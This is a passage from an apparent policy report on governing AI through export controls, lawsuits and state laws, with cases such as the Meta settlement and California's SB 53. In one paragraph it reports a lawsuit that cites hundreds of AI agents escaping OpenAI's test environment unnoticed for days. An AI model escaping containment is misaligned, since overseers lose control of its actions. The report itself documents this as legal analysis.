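Export controls are the main exception to the weakness of presidential action on AI. They rest on the Export Control Reform Act, which Congress passed as part of the 2018 defense bill. The act explicitly allows the executive branch to restrict exports for national security and exempts most of these decisions from the usual requirements for public comment and court review. The Commerce Department therefore doesn't have to rely on a broad reading of an old law, and companies have little chance of overturning its rules in court. Violators can face prison and heavy fines.

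In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of chips that exceeded set levels of both computing performance and communication speed. Nvidia responded with versions that kept most of the computing performance but communicated more slowly, which put them just outside the limits. A year later the department extended the restrictions to those chips by removing the speed criterion, which did not require a new law.

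The same freedom makes the rules unstable. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have divided most of the world into tiers with different access to AI chips. The Trump administration withdrew it in May, two days before companies had to comply. The Trump administration also reversed its own decisions. It restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in April and lifted the restriction in July. In December it agreed to allow sales of the more powerful H200 to China, with a share of the revenue going to the US government.

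The latest rule took effect on November 19, 2026. Before then, Chinese companies could use advanced chips by renting them in data centers abroad. The rule requires licenses for chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The chip measures in the defense bill would partly address the instability, because a president could not simply withdraw a ban written into law.

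### The five tests

| Substitute | Speed | Reach | Force | Durability | Technical fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency rule under an old law | Years | Often a whole industry | Legal penalties | Depends on courts and elections | Limited by old definitions |
| FTC order | Often years after the harm | One company | Weak at first, strong for repeat violations | About 20 years | Good for that company |
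| Executive order | Days to months | Federal agencies, and companies only where a statute allows | Usually weak for companies | Until a president revokes it | Easy to revise |
| Condition on federal money | Months | Contractors and recipients | Loss of the money | Until a president changes it | Easy to revise |
| Voluntary testing | Weeks to months | Companies that agree | None | While both sides cooperate | Very good |
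| Export control | Weeks to months | Anyone dealing in covered goods | Criminal and civil penalties | Power lasts, rules often change | Good for chips |

Agency rules come closest to a statute in reach and force, but they lose much of the speed that usually justifies acting without Congress. The first petition on greenhouse gases took 11 years to lead to a car standard. Presidential action is faster, but the next president can reverse it just as quickly.

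Party control doesn't fully explain why some policies last longer than others. The biotechnology framework outlasted seven presidencies because neither party had much reason to attack it. An interpretation is also safer if the statute clearly grants discretion, as with electricity prices, or if companies have already made investments that depend on it. Freeman and Spence expected such investments to make many agency policies durable. A power plant can operate for decades, so the effects of a rule may outlast the rule itself. Companies can usually change how they test an AI model much sooner, so a short-lived testing rule would probably have less lasting effect.

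These powers also leave a gap for the most capable AI systems. The FTC could punish a developer that lied about its safety testing, and export rules can limit who gets advanced chips. But no existing statute clearly lets an agency require every frontier developer to test its models, or lets the agency suspend a model that fails.

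## Lawsuits and liability

A parent who believes that a chatbot harmed their child can sue the developer without waiting for Congress or an agency to act. Most such claims rest on tort law, which is made largely by state judges and requires people who wrongfully injure others to pay for the damage. Others rest on statutes that let individuals or state officials sue. Polarization in Congress can't stop these lawsuits, since they don't need votes from both parties, but existing federal law sometimes blocks them.

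### How a lawsuit changes conduct

In an ordinary negligence case, the parent would have to prove that the developer owed the child a duty of reasonable care and breached it, for example by releasing the chatbot without a safeguard that a careful company would have used. The parent would also have to prove causation (the breach led to the injury) and damages (a loss that the court can express in money).

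One award seldom matters to a large company, but other people with the same complaint can use the same evidence. Suppose a company expects 1,000 claims of $1 million each and thinks it would lose one in five. Its expected liability is $200 million, so a $50 million safeguard that prevents most of the injuries is worth adding. Companies often settle before a verdict, and they can agree to change the product as well as pay money. Insurers can also put pressure on companies that nobody has sued, by charging more for risky practices or refusing to cover them. In January 2026 the main American supplier of standard policy wording introduced optional exclusions for generative AI.

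Lawsuits also bring out information, because in discovery, the stage before trial, each side can make the other hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. Agencies can demand records too, but only as far as their statutes allow, and no federal agency clearly has a general power to inspect how frontier developers test their models. Hendricks (2026) reports in *'No corporation is too powerful'* that a New Mexico judge quoted a private email from Mark Zuckerberg about a change to Facebook's privacy settings. Zuckerberg wrote that users should get a chance to change them, "but obviously don't encourage it".

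Companies can resist discovery, and a settlement can keep documents from the public. In July 2026, The New York Times and 16 other media organizations asked a court to penalize OpenAI for allegedly withholding evidence in their lawsuits, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New York Times and other publishers ask court to penalize OpenAI* (2026).

### Who has the right to sue

Congress has added private rights of action to statutes more often as the parties have moved apart, because a Congress that distrusts the president wants enforcement that the president can't stop. According to Farhang, 30 percent of the commands in the significant regulatory laws of 2003 to 2008 had one. Congress can also make losing companies pay the winner's legal fees, so that lawyers will take small claims.

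Illinois and Texas both passed laws on biometric data, such as face scans, but the laws differ in who can sue. The Illinois law of 2008 lets individuals sue and collect $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. The Texas law of 2009 allows penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, but only the attorney general can sue.

Illinois users sued Facebook in 2015 over its photo-tagging feature. The suit led to the $650 million settlement and probably contributed to Facebook's decision to close its face recognition system in November 2021. Texas didn't bring its first case under its own biometric privacy law until February 2022, too late to have influenced that decision. It sued Facebook's parent company, Meta, which settled for $1.4 billion in 2024.

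The Illinois law also shows how private suits can create excessive liability. In 2023 the state's supreme court ruled that a company commits a new violation every time it scans the same person without consent. The restaurant chain White Castle, whose workers used fingerprints to log in, estimated that it could owe $17 billion. Eighteen months after the ruling, the legislature limited each person to one recovery. Democrats controlled the whole state government, so they could correct the law without Republican support. A majority in Congress usually can't act without the other party.

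### Social media on trial

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a young woman who said she became addicted to social media as a child. It awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. Both companies have appealed. According to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026), the woman's lawyers focused on design features such as autoplay because Section 230 protects companies from liability for what other people post.

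New Mexico's attorney general won two larger cases against Meta under a 1970 consumer protection law. In the first, over child safety, a jury set a $375 million penalty in March. In August a judge added $567 million for treatment and prevention and ordered Meta to improve age verification and reduce addictive features, according to the Associated Press's *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026). Meta said it would appeal.

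The second case concerned misleading statements about privacy and harmful content. The jury counted almost 44 million violations. At the maximum of $5,000 each, Meta would have owed about $219.5 billion, but in October the judge reduced this to $25 billion, or about $570 per violation. Hendricks reports that Meta had asked for a limit of $3.45 billion and that an appeal could take three or four years, with interest of 15 percent a year.

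These amounts do not seem to follow a consistent policy. The privacy penalty is roughly $12,000 per New Mexico resident. That summer Meta had paid 46 other states and two territories $459 million to resolve their cases, or at most a few dollars per resident.

### The Meta settlement as legislation

The largest settlement over social media came from a suit that 29 states filed against Meta in 2023 over harm to teenagers. Officials from both parties, including the attorneys general of California and Tennessee, led the investigation behind the suit. On August 26, 2026, in the second week of trial, Meta agreed to settle with 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories. A federal judge quickly approved the deal, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

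Meta admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to pay between $12.1 billion and $17.1 billion to settle with states. The maximum is about 8.5 percent of its 2025 revenue, which was $201 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). Users under 18 will have a default limit of two hours a day, which only a parent can change, and no access between midnight and 6 a.m. Meta must also stop notifications during school hours and offer a feed that isn't personalized. Most terms last ten years, but the daily limit and nighttime block initially last five, according to CyberInsider.

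Several of these terms resemble what supporters of the Kids Online Safety Act have sought since 2022, so the states obtained from one company part of what Congress has failed to require of all companies. Something similar happened with tobacco. In June 1998 the Senate fell three votes short of ending a filibuster against a national tobacco bill, and that November cigarette companies agreed to pay the states more than $200 billion and restrict their advertising. Shahid (2026), in *Meta's Multibillion-Dollar Settlement Left a Lot to Be Desired*, rejects the comparison because Meta's algorithms keep changing. A list of app features may be outdated well before the ten years are up, while a ban on billboards works as long as billboards exist.

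Meta will pay the states $5 billion of the total only if they persuade its competitors to make similar commitments. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, found no precedent for a company paying officials a bounty to impose rules on its rivals. TikTok copied the idea in September, agreeing to pay Alabama $116.2 million up front and another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle with it.

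These arrangements give a settlement some of the reach of a statute without public hearings or a vote. Jackson (2026), in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids or a Digital Rights Risk?*, reports that some critics also think the Meta terms would have been unconstitutional if a legislature or court had imposed them. A company can agree to restrictions that the First Amendment might not allow the government to impose.

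The state deal left thousands of private suits pending. Judges had planned to try a few of these as bellwethers, test cases that help both sides estimate what the rest are worth. Most bellwethers have settled instead, often confidentially. Bansal (2026), in *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?*, quotes law professor Eric Goldman, who points out that the parties therefore don't get the data they need. Settlements also set no legal precedent, so a company that hasn't been sued learns little about what the law requires.

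### Rice and carbon dioxide

Test trials did work in a biotechnology case. In August 2006 the Department of Agriculture announced that traces of Bayer's unapproved genetically engineered rice had turned up in the American rice supply. Export markets tightened their rules and prices fell. The department investigated for more than a year and took no action against the company. But farmers sued, Bayer lost several early trials, and in 2011 it agreed to pay up to $750 million to about 11,000 growers. The farmers could prove causation because genetic tests identified the rice and the fall in price was easy to see.

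Causation is much harder to prove for climate change, because emissions from millions of sources mix in the atmosphere. The main American cases have been decided on whether courts may hear them at all, a question that comes before causation. In 2004 eight states and New York City sued five power companies under federal common law, the small body of federal law that judges make without a statute. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim in 2011, holding that Congress had displaced such suits by giving EPA authority over greenhouse gases, whether or not EPA used it. When an agency doesn't use its authority, people can therefore be left without a regulation and unable to bring this kind of suit.

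The 2011 decision left open claims under state law. In 2018 the city of Boulder and two Colorado counties sued ExxonMobil and Suncor for the local costs of climate change, accusing them of misleading the public about fossil fuels. The companies spent years trying to move the case to federal court. Colorado's supreme court let the case proceed in May 2025. The companies then took it to the US Supreme Court, and the case has not gone to trial more than eight years after it was filed.

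Most suits over injuries from AI also rest on state law. If the oil companies win on the ground that federal regulation preempts state-law claims like these, AI developers could make a similar argument once Congress gives an agency authority over their models.

### Suits over AI

Megan Garcia brought the first prominent chatbot case after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024, following months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the case and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed in January 2026 to settle this case and several others, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the death.

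OpenAI faces similar claims in two suits filed by June 2026, one over a teenager's fatal overdose and the other by the state of Florida, according to Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026). Both suits also name its chief executive, Sam Altman. The Florida Attorney General alleges that Altman "personally directed" ChatGPT's design and safety policies. Shareholders bear most of the cost when a company pays, so the risk of personal liability could influence an executive more than the risk of the company being held liable.

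Old privacy statutes can also apply to AI. A class action accuses OpenAI of passing users' ChatGPT queries to Meta and Google without consent. It seeks $5,000 per violation under California's penal code, which could add up to billions of dollars, according to The Deep Dive's *Class Action Accuses OpenAI of Routing ChatGPT Queries to Meta and Google*.

In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, the largest AI settlement so far, to resolve a copyright suit over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. A judge had ruled that training on the books was fair use, a lawful exception to copyright, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. The settlement pays about $3,000 per work, while a jury could have awarded up to $150,000 per work for willful infringement, according to Levy's *OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI Hit With Copyright Suit from Writers*. These figures imply that the settlement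 covers about 500,000 works and that Anthropic would have owed $75 billion at the maximum rate. The deal makes piracy expensive for developers, but it doesn't stop them from training on books they have bought. Some authors rejected the settlement and sued separately for more.

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits asked a California court to stop five companies from developing or deploying new AI models. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on a state law against unfair business practices. The plaintiffs cite company leaders' own warnings and an incident in July when hundreds of AI agents got out of OpenAI's test environment. They say OpenAI didn't notice for days.

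The suit asks for a court order rather than damages, which makes sense if the harm would come too late to compensate anyone. But under this law, private plaintiffs must show that they personally lost money or property, and a judge may think that only a legislature should decide whether to halt an industry. Even a complete victory wouldn't bind developers outside the suit, including those in China. If the case survives the first motions to dismiss, discovery may be more valuable to the plaintiffs than their chance of winning the order.

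### What stands in the way

Section 230 is probably a weaker defense for AI developers than for social media companies. It covers content that someone else provides, but a chatbot generates its own replies, and courts have not fully settled whether the law covers them. The First Amendment may be a stronger defense. If a chatbot's replies count as speech, a court will be more reluctant to punish a company for their content than for something like failing to verify a user's age.

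Causation is often the best defense in practice. Gregory Dickinson, a law professor, told Bansal that it is hard for a plaintiff to show that a specific feature caused her harm. A teenager who used a chatbot may already have been depressed, and a terrorist who asked one for help might have found the same information elsewhere. When an AI agent breaks into a computer system by itself, however, its logs may record exactly what it did.

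For the worst risks, the problem is that no company could pay. Let W be the company's total wealth, H the harm from a disaster, and r the amount by which a safeguard reduces the yearly chance of that disaster. The safeguard is worth its yearly cost to society if the cost is below r × H. But the company can't lose more than it has, so liability gives it a reason to pay only up to:

r × min(H, W)

Suppose a disaster would cost $10 trillion, the company is worth $1 trillion, and a safeguard costing $20 billion a year would cut the yearly risk from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The safeguard would reduce society's expected losses by $50 billion a year, but it would reduce the company's expected liability by only $5 billion, because the company can't pay more than it is worth. The company would therefore not buy it. Insurance could in principle cover the remaining damages, but the nonprofits quote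 a securities filing in which Anthropic warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

### Strict liability

A developer that took every reasonable precaution owes nothing under negligence law, even if its model causes a disaster. Strict liability, which courts already apply to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting with explosives, would make the developer pay for the harm anyway.

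The main argument for strict liability is that nobody yet knows what counts as reasonable care in building a frontier model. In a negligence case a jury would have to decide that, but under strict liability the developer, which knows the most about the risks, would have to decide which precautions are worth their cost and whether to release the model. State courts could also adopt strict liability without legislation.

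*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the law professor Gabriel Weil, proposes strict liability combined with punitive damages for near misses. Suppose an AI system causes $10 million of damage in an incident that had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion. The expected cost of that disaster was $1 billion, which the court would add to the award so that the developer paid for the risk while it still could. But the probability would be little more than a guess. The punitive damages would also be 100 times the compensation, and the Supreme Court has said that a ratio above nine will rarely be constitutional.

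A common objection to strict liability is that developers pay for all the harm their products cause but receive only part of the benefit. If a medical model is worth $5 billion to the public, earns its developer $500 million and causes $1 billion of harm, the developer will withdraw it, even though society would be $4 billion better off with it. It is also unclear who should pay when a criminal misuses a model that another company has modified. And judges may refuse to extend the rule for explosives to AI, because that rule generally doesn't apply to common activities.

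Strict liability also doesn't solve the problem of harm too large for any company to pay for. Congress faced this problem with nuclear power, which private insurers wouldn't fully cover. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required reactor operators to carry insurance and capped their total liability, and the operators now share a pool of about $16 billion. Weil also proposes compulsory insurance for AI. That would require a statute, so gridlock in Congress is a bigger obstacle to it than to the rest of the plan.

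### Lawsuits and the five tests

Suits usually come years after the harm, and then take years more.

| Case | First suit | Result | Years from suit to result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered rice | 2006 | Up to $750 million (2011) | 5 |
| Facebook face recognition, Illinois | 2015 | $650 million (2021) | 6 |
| Boulder climate suit | 2018 | No trial yet | More than 8 |
| States against Meta | 2023 | $12.1–17.1 billion and design changes (2026) | 3 |
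| Authors against Anthropic | 2024 | $1.5 billion (2025) | 1 |

A product can change completely before a lawsuit is decided. After the FTC lost an antitrust case against Meta that it had filed in 2020, many observers concluded that antitrust litigation can't keep up with technology companies, according to Tech Policy Press' *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (2025). The Anthropic case was quick partly because the law set the damages per book in advance, so the company could see how much it might lose.

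The main strength of lawsuits is their force. No FTC privacy penalty is nearly as large as the New Mexico judgment or the Meta settlement, and the threat of another such payout can influence companies that aren't being sued. But a judgment or settlement formally binds only the parties, so its reach is limited unless rivals settle too.

Some lawsuit outcomes last longer than others. An appeals court can overturn a verdict, and a legislature can change the law behind it, as Illinois did. A court-approved settlement is harder to undo, and a new president can't suspend it as Trump suspended the TikTok law, because the states can enforce it themselves.

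The duty of reasonable care suits changing technology better than a statute with a fixed computing threshold, because it applies to a new kind of model without amendment. But a developer may not learn what the duty requires until someone has been hurt and a jury has decided the case.

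## State laws

A state statute can set requirements for companies before anyone is hurt, which a lawsuit rarely does. States often pass such laws while Congress is deadlocked, and one state's law can change what companies do across the country. But Congress can override state laws, as it did with Vermont's law on genetically modified food.

### Why states can act

At the start of 2025, one party held the governorship and both legislative chambers in 38 states. Most state legislatures have no filibuster, so that party doesn't need the opposition's votes. These legislatures are often polarized. California's legislature had the widest gap between the parties in Martín Vilató's study of climate bills, but the state has regulated technology more than most. Its record suggests that polarization stops laws mainly where the minority party can block them.

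In about half the states, voters can put a proposed law on the ballot, so legislators sometimes pass a compromise to avoid a stricter ballot measure. The governor can veto a bill, and where one party controls the legislature, that veto is often the main obstacle to enacting a bill.

A company that faces a strict rule in one state can leave that state, make a separate version for it, or follow the rule everywhere. David Vogel, a political scientist, called the last response the "California effect" in *Trading Up* (1995), after the state's car emissions standards. Let P be the company's profit in the state after meeting the rule there, S the cost of keeping a separate version, and E the cost of following the rule in all the other states. The company follows the rule everywhere if:

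E < min(P, S)

Suppose a food company earns $5 million in a state, separate packaging for that state would cost $10 million, and new labels for the rest of the country would cost $3 million. The company will relabel everywhere because that costs less than making separate packaging or leaving the state. A large state has more influence because companies earn more there and few can afford to leave. But a small state can have the same effect if its rule is cheap to follow and a separate version is expensive.

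A frontier AI developer usually trains one model for the whole country, so a state rule on testing that model tends to apply nationwide in practice. A rule about what a chatbot may say to children is easier to confine to one state, because the company can check where a user is.

### Vermont's food labels

In May 2014 Vermont passed a law requiring labels on genetically modified food from July 1, 2016. Connecticut and Maine had already passed similar laws, but theirs, unlike Vermont's, would take effect only if enough nearby states joined them. Vermont required packaged food with genetically modified ingredients to carry words such as "produced with genetic engineering", and a violation could cost $1,000 a day for each product. The law exempted restaurant meals, as well as meat and milk from animals that had eaten modified crops.

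Food manufacturers sued within weeks, and in April 2015 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued. The manufacturers also asked Congress for help, and in July 2015 the House voted 275 to 150 to forbid state labeling requirements and leave labels voluntary. In March 2016 a similar Senate bill got only 48 of the 60 votes it needed to overcome a filibuster, which left the state's law intact.

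Two days after the Senate vote, General Mills said it would label its products nationwide because separate labels for Vermont, which had about 0.2 percent of the country's population, would cost too much. Campbell Soup had made a similar commitment in January, and Mars, Kellogg and ConAgra followed within a week. Some companies considered withdrawing from part of the Vermont market, and Coca-Cola warned that some less popular drinks might temporarily disappear from stores there.

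Manufacturers now had a reason to accept a federal mandate, as long as it was weaker than Vermont's and kept states from requiring different labels. Supporters of labeling could get a nationwide requirement. Pat Roberts, the Republican chair of the Senate Agriculture Committee, and Debbie Stabenow, its senior Democrat, announced a deal on June 23, 2016. The Senate passed the bill 63 to 30 and the House 306 to 117, and President Obama signed it on July 29, four weeks after Vermont's law took effect.

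The federal law requires companies to disclose "bioengineered" ingredients, but it lets them do so through a digital code that shoppers have to scan with a phone. The Department of Agriculture can audit a company and publish the results, but it can't fine the company or recall the food. In its 2018 rules, the department excluded sugar and oils so refined that tests find no modified genetic material. An appeals court held in October 2025 that this exclusion was unlawful.

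Preemption began when Obama signed the law, but companies didn't have to comply with the federal rules until January 2022. So for more than five years, no state could enforce its own labeling requirement and the federal one was not yet mandatory. Critics of the FRONTIER Act worry about the same kind of gap.

Vermont's labels on genetically modified food seem to have done little harm to the industry. Jane Kolodinsky and Jayson Lusk (2018) found that opposition to such food fell 19 percent in Vermont after the labels appeared, compared with the rest of the country, though they measured attitudes rather than sales.

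In pivotal politics terms, Vermont's law changed the status quo in Congress. Neither side had been able to get 60 votes for its preferred law, but both preferred the compromise to letting Vermont set the terms for the market. The resulting federal law was weaker than Vermont's but stronger than what the other 49 states had before.

### Privacy

California's privacy law also began with a threat. Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, paid for a campaign that gathered more than 600,000 signatures for a ballot measure, then offered to withdraw it if the legislature passed a law instead. Legislators passed one unanimously on June 28, 2018, the last day he could withdraw the measure. Technology companies disliked the bill but preferred it to the ballot measure, which would have been harder for the legislature to amend.

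Since 2020 Californians have been able to see and delete the data a company holds on them and to stop its sale. They can sue only over certain data breaches. In November 2020 voters approved a second measure that created a privacy agency and made the law harder to weaken.

Most other states copied Virginia's 2021 law instead. Reuters reported that an Amazon lobbyist had given the bill's sponsor the first draft. The law doesn't let individuals sue, has no specialized agency to enforce it, and gives companies 30 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can act. It also counts a transfer of data as a sale only if the buyer pays money. A retailer that gives an advertising company its customer list in return for free services has therefore sold the data under California's law but not under Virginia's.

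In 2024 two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and U.S. PIRG, graded the first 14 state privacy laws. They gave nearly half of them an F and none an A. Both groups favor strict laws, but the lack of private lawsuits is a fact. Maryland's 2024 law is an exception to the trend toward weaker laws. It limits companies to the data they reasonably need to provide what a customer asked for, and bans the sale of sensitive data.

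California's law had only a partial effect outside the state. Microsoft extended the law's main rights to customers across the country, but other companies offered them only to Californians because they could easily sort users by state.

### Carbon trading and cars

In January 2009, months before the House passed its cap-and-trade bill, ten northeastern states started their own system for power plants, the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative. Brian Murray and Peter Maniloff (2015) estimated that the region's emissions would have been 24 percent higher without it. But plants in neighboring states could sell electricity into the region without buying allowances, and Harrison Fell and Maniloff (2018) estimated that their extra emissions canceled about half of the reduction. Membership has also changed with state elections. New Jersey left under a Republican governor and returned under a Democrat,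 and Virginia joined in 2021 and left at the end of 2023.

The Clean Air Act gives California's car standards wider reach. It lets California set stricter standards than the federal ones if the EPA grants a waiver, and it lets other states copy them. One California rule would have ended sales of new cars that run only on gasoline by 2035, and eleven other states had adopted it.

Congress used the Congressional Review Act to revoke the waiver for that rule in May 2025, along with two for trucks. The act lets a simple majority cancel recent agency rules, and Republicans had used it against the broadband privacy rule in 2017. The Senate's parliamentarian had advised that the act didn't cover the waivers, but the Senate voted 51 to 44 to revoke the car waiver. California and ten other states sued on the day Trump signed the measures. The filibuster therefore protects a state policy that depends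 on an agency's permission less than it protected Vermont's labels.

### Net neutrality

California passed its own net neutrality law in September 2018, after the FCC repealed the federal rules. The Justice Department sued the same day, and California agreed to delay enforcement. The department dropped its case in February 2021, after the presidency changed hands. Broadband companies continued a separate suit, but an appeals court ruled against them in January 2022. The court reasoned that the FCC had given up its authority over broadband when it reclassified the service, and so could not preempt state rules.

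The ruling means that an administration that deregulates an industry can't easily stop states from regulating it unless Congress gives it that power. California's law also survived the 2025 decision that ended the federal rules. AT&T had let some services pay to be exempt from customers' data limits, and it ended this practice nationwide in 2021, citing California's law.

### Laws on frontier AI

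In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a strict bill on frontier models. It would have required annual independent audits and incident reports within 72 hours, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The penalty for a first violation could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and appointed a group of experts, who reported in June 2025. SB 53 was based on their advice and was much narrower, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). An early version passed the state senate 37 to 0, and Newsom signed the final one in September 2025.

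SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. Frontier developers must also publish a report on each new model and normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident. The law protects employees who warn of serious dangers. It doesn't require independent audits, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Under SB 1047, the penalty for a first violation could have reached $100 million for a model whose computing cost $1 billion.

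New York's RAISE Act followed a similar path. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul made her approval conditional on amendments, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*, and signed the act on December 19, 2025. *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026) found that the changes brought the act closer to California's law. The maximum fine is now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

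New York kept the 72-hour reporting deadline, but the reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public may never see them (Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026)). The exemption may make companies more candid, but it keeps outside researchers from learning about failures. On November 17, 2026, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026)).

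Illinois went further than both by requiring an independent auditor to check whether developers follow their own policies. The bill won nearly unanimous support, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

None of these laws sets a limit on acceptable risk. A developer could comply fully by publishing a framework with a low standard and meeting it. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that usually favors light regulation, still calls mandatory transparency the right start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Even a weak framework gives officials a written commitment to enforce.

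### Colorado's law

Colorado addressed a different problem, discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, insurance or similar opportunities. Its AI Act of May 2024 required developers and the companies using these systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The companies using them also had to assess their effects. The legislature postponed the law's start from February to June 30, 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, but the law never took effect.

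On May 14, 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, which replaces the Colorado AI Act and removes its duty of care and impact assessments. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that if a bank's software contributes to the rejection of a loan, the bank must have given notice that it uses such software and must explain the decision within 30 days. The applicant can ask the bank to correct wrong data and to have a person reconsider, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The old law would also have required the bank to check whether its software treated groups of applicants unfairly.

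Only the attorney general can enforce Colorado's new law. Penalties reach $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, but until 2030 companies usually get 60 days to fix a problem first. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* objects that the law exempts many industries likely to use these systems.

| Law | What legislators or the governor removed | In force |
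|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | SB 1047's audits and larger penalties | Since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Ban on releasing dangerous models, larger fines | From January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Kept the transparency approach and added audits | From 2027 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Duty to prevent discrimination, impact assessments | From January 1, 2027 |

In early December 2026, California's was thus the only one of these four laws in force.

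### Where state legislators agree

The provisions that disappeared fit a pattern in a survey reported in *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff). The survey on AI went to all 7,355 state legislators in December 2021, and 129 offices in 44 states responded. About 65 percent preferred to start regulating AI immediately, with no significant difference between the parties, but 45 percent supported requiring risk assessments of certain products, again without a clear party divide.

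The parties differed more over how to regulate. Most Republicans preferred looser oversight, and 38 percent chose formal government regulation, compared with 67 percent of Democrats. Republicans were also about 31 percentage points less likely than Democrats to support giving government more capacity and expertise in AI.

The response rate was about 2 percent, and legislators who already cared about AI may have been more likely to answer. With roughly 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, the survey could also miss a real 15-point gap between the parties. It is therefore better evidence of the large disagreements than of the apparent consensus. The answers also predate ChatGPT and the industry's later lobbying.

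Jacobson and colleagues also studied four bills that passed. A 2019 Idaho bill originally required proof that software used in bail decisions was free of bias. The legislature passed the bill unanimously after its Republican sponsor dropped that requirement but kept public access to the software's documents. Illinois legislators of both parties agreed in 2019 that employers should tell applicants when AI reviews their video interviews. Two years later, some Republicans opposed requiring employers to report applicants' race. In Colorado, a 2021 law on discrimination in insurance passed along party lines, but a 2022 law restricting facial recognition won some Republican votes.

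These cases suggest that legislators cooperate on transparency and divide when a bill resembles an older dispute, such as the one over racial discrimination. Because the study covered only successful bills, it can't show how often transparency bills fail. But the later votes on frontier AI in California and Illinois fit the pattern, as does the trouble over Colorado's first law.

### The federal counterattack

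On December 11, 2025, after Congress had refused to block state AI laws, Trump issued an executive order against them. It told the attorney general to create a task force to challenge laws that are more than "minimally burdensome", and told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered harmful. The order also threatened states' broadband money and other grants. According to ABC News, the White House said it would spare laws that protect consumers and children or prevent fraud.

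An executive order can't override a state law by itself. The administration needs a statute, a valid agency rule or a constitutional argument. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to pass a preemption statute by the end of the year, according to the law firm Proskauer. The threat to withhold grants also has a legal weakness, because the Constitution gives Congress power over spending. By June there was no sign that the White House had withheld any money, and states had introduced more AI bills than in 2025.

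The Justice Department has also supported companies' lawsuits. Elon Musk's xAI sued Colorado on April 9, 2026, and the department moved to join the case two weeks later. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) called this the department's first intervention against a state AI law. The Justice Department (2026) argued that the law violated the Constitution's equal protection guarantee because it required companies to prevent unintended differences between groups but exempted programs to increase diversity. That argument would be of little use against SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which don't deal with discrimination.

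Colorado's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement, and Polis signed the replacement law 20 days after the department intervened. The lawsuit probably added pressure, but it wasn't the only cause. Polis had criticized the original law when he signed it in 2024, and a working group had been revising it long before xAI sued.

xAI has done less well where states resisted. Minnesota banned AI tools that create fake nude images, with penalties of $500,000 per violation, and xAI challenged the ban as a restriction on speech. The Justice Department supported the company, according to Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*. A federal judge refused to block the law on September 4, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue, and xAI appealed (AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). The judge didn't decide whether the ban violates the First Amendment.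 Another judge refused to block California's law on disclosing training data, which xAI has also taken to an appeals court, as Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports.

In November the Justice Department created a second task force, which coordinates criminal and civil enforcement against the misuse of AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). It is separate from the group that challenges state laws.

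### The patchwork dispute

Companies complain that different state laws create an expensive patchwork. For example, rules on automated decisions are due to take effect in California and Colorado on January 1, 2027. Suppose a small employer uses software to rank job applicants, and a manager reviews the ranking along with other information before making the final choice. Colorado's law applies if the ranking affects the result. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that California's rules apply only if the software substantially replaces human judgment, and that they exempt many small businesses. The employer therefore needs two legal analyses for the same tool.

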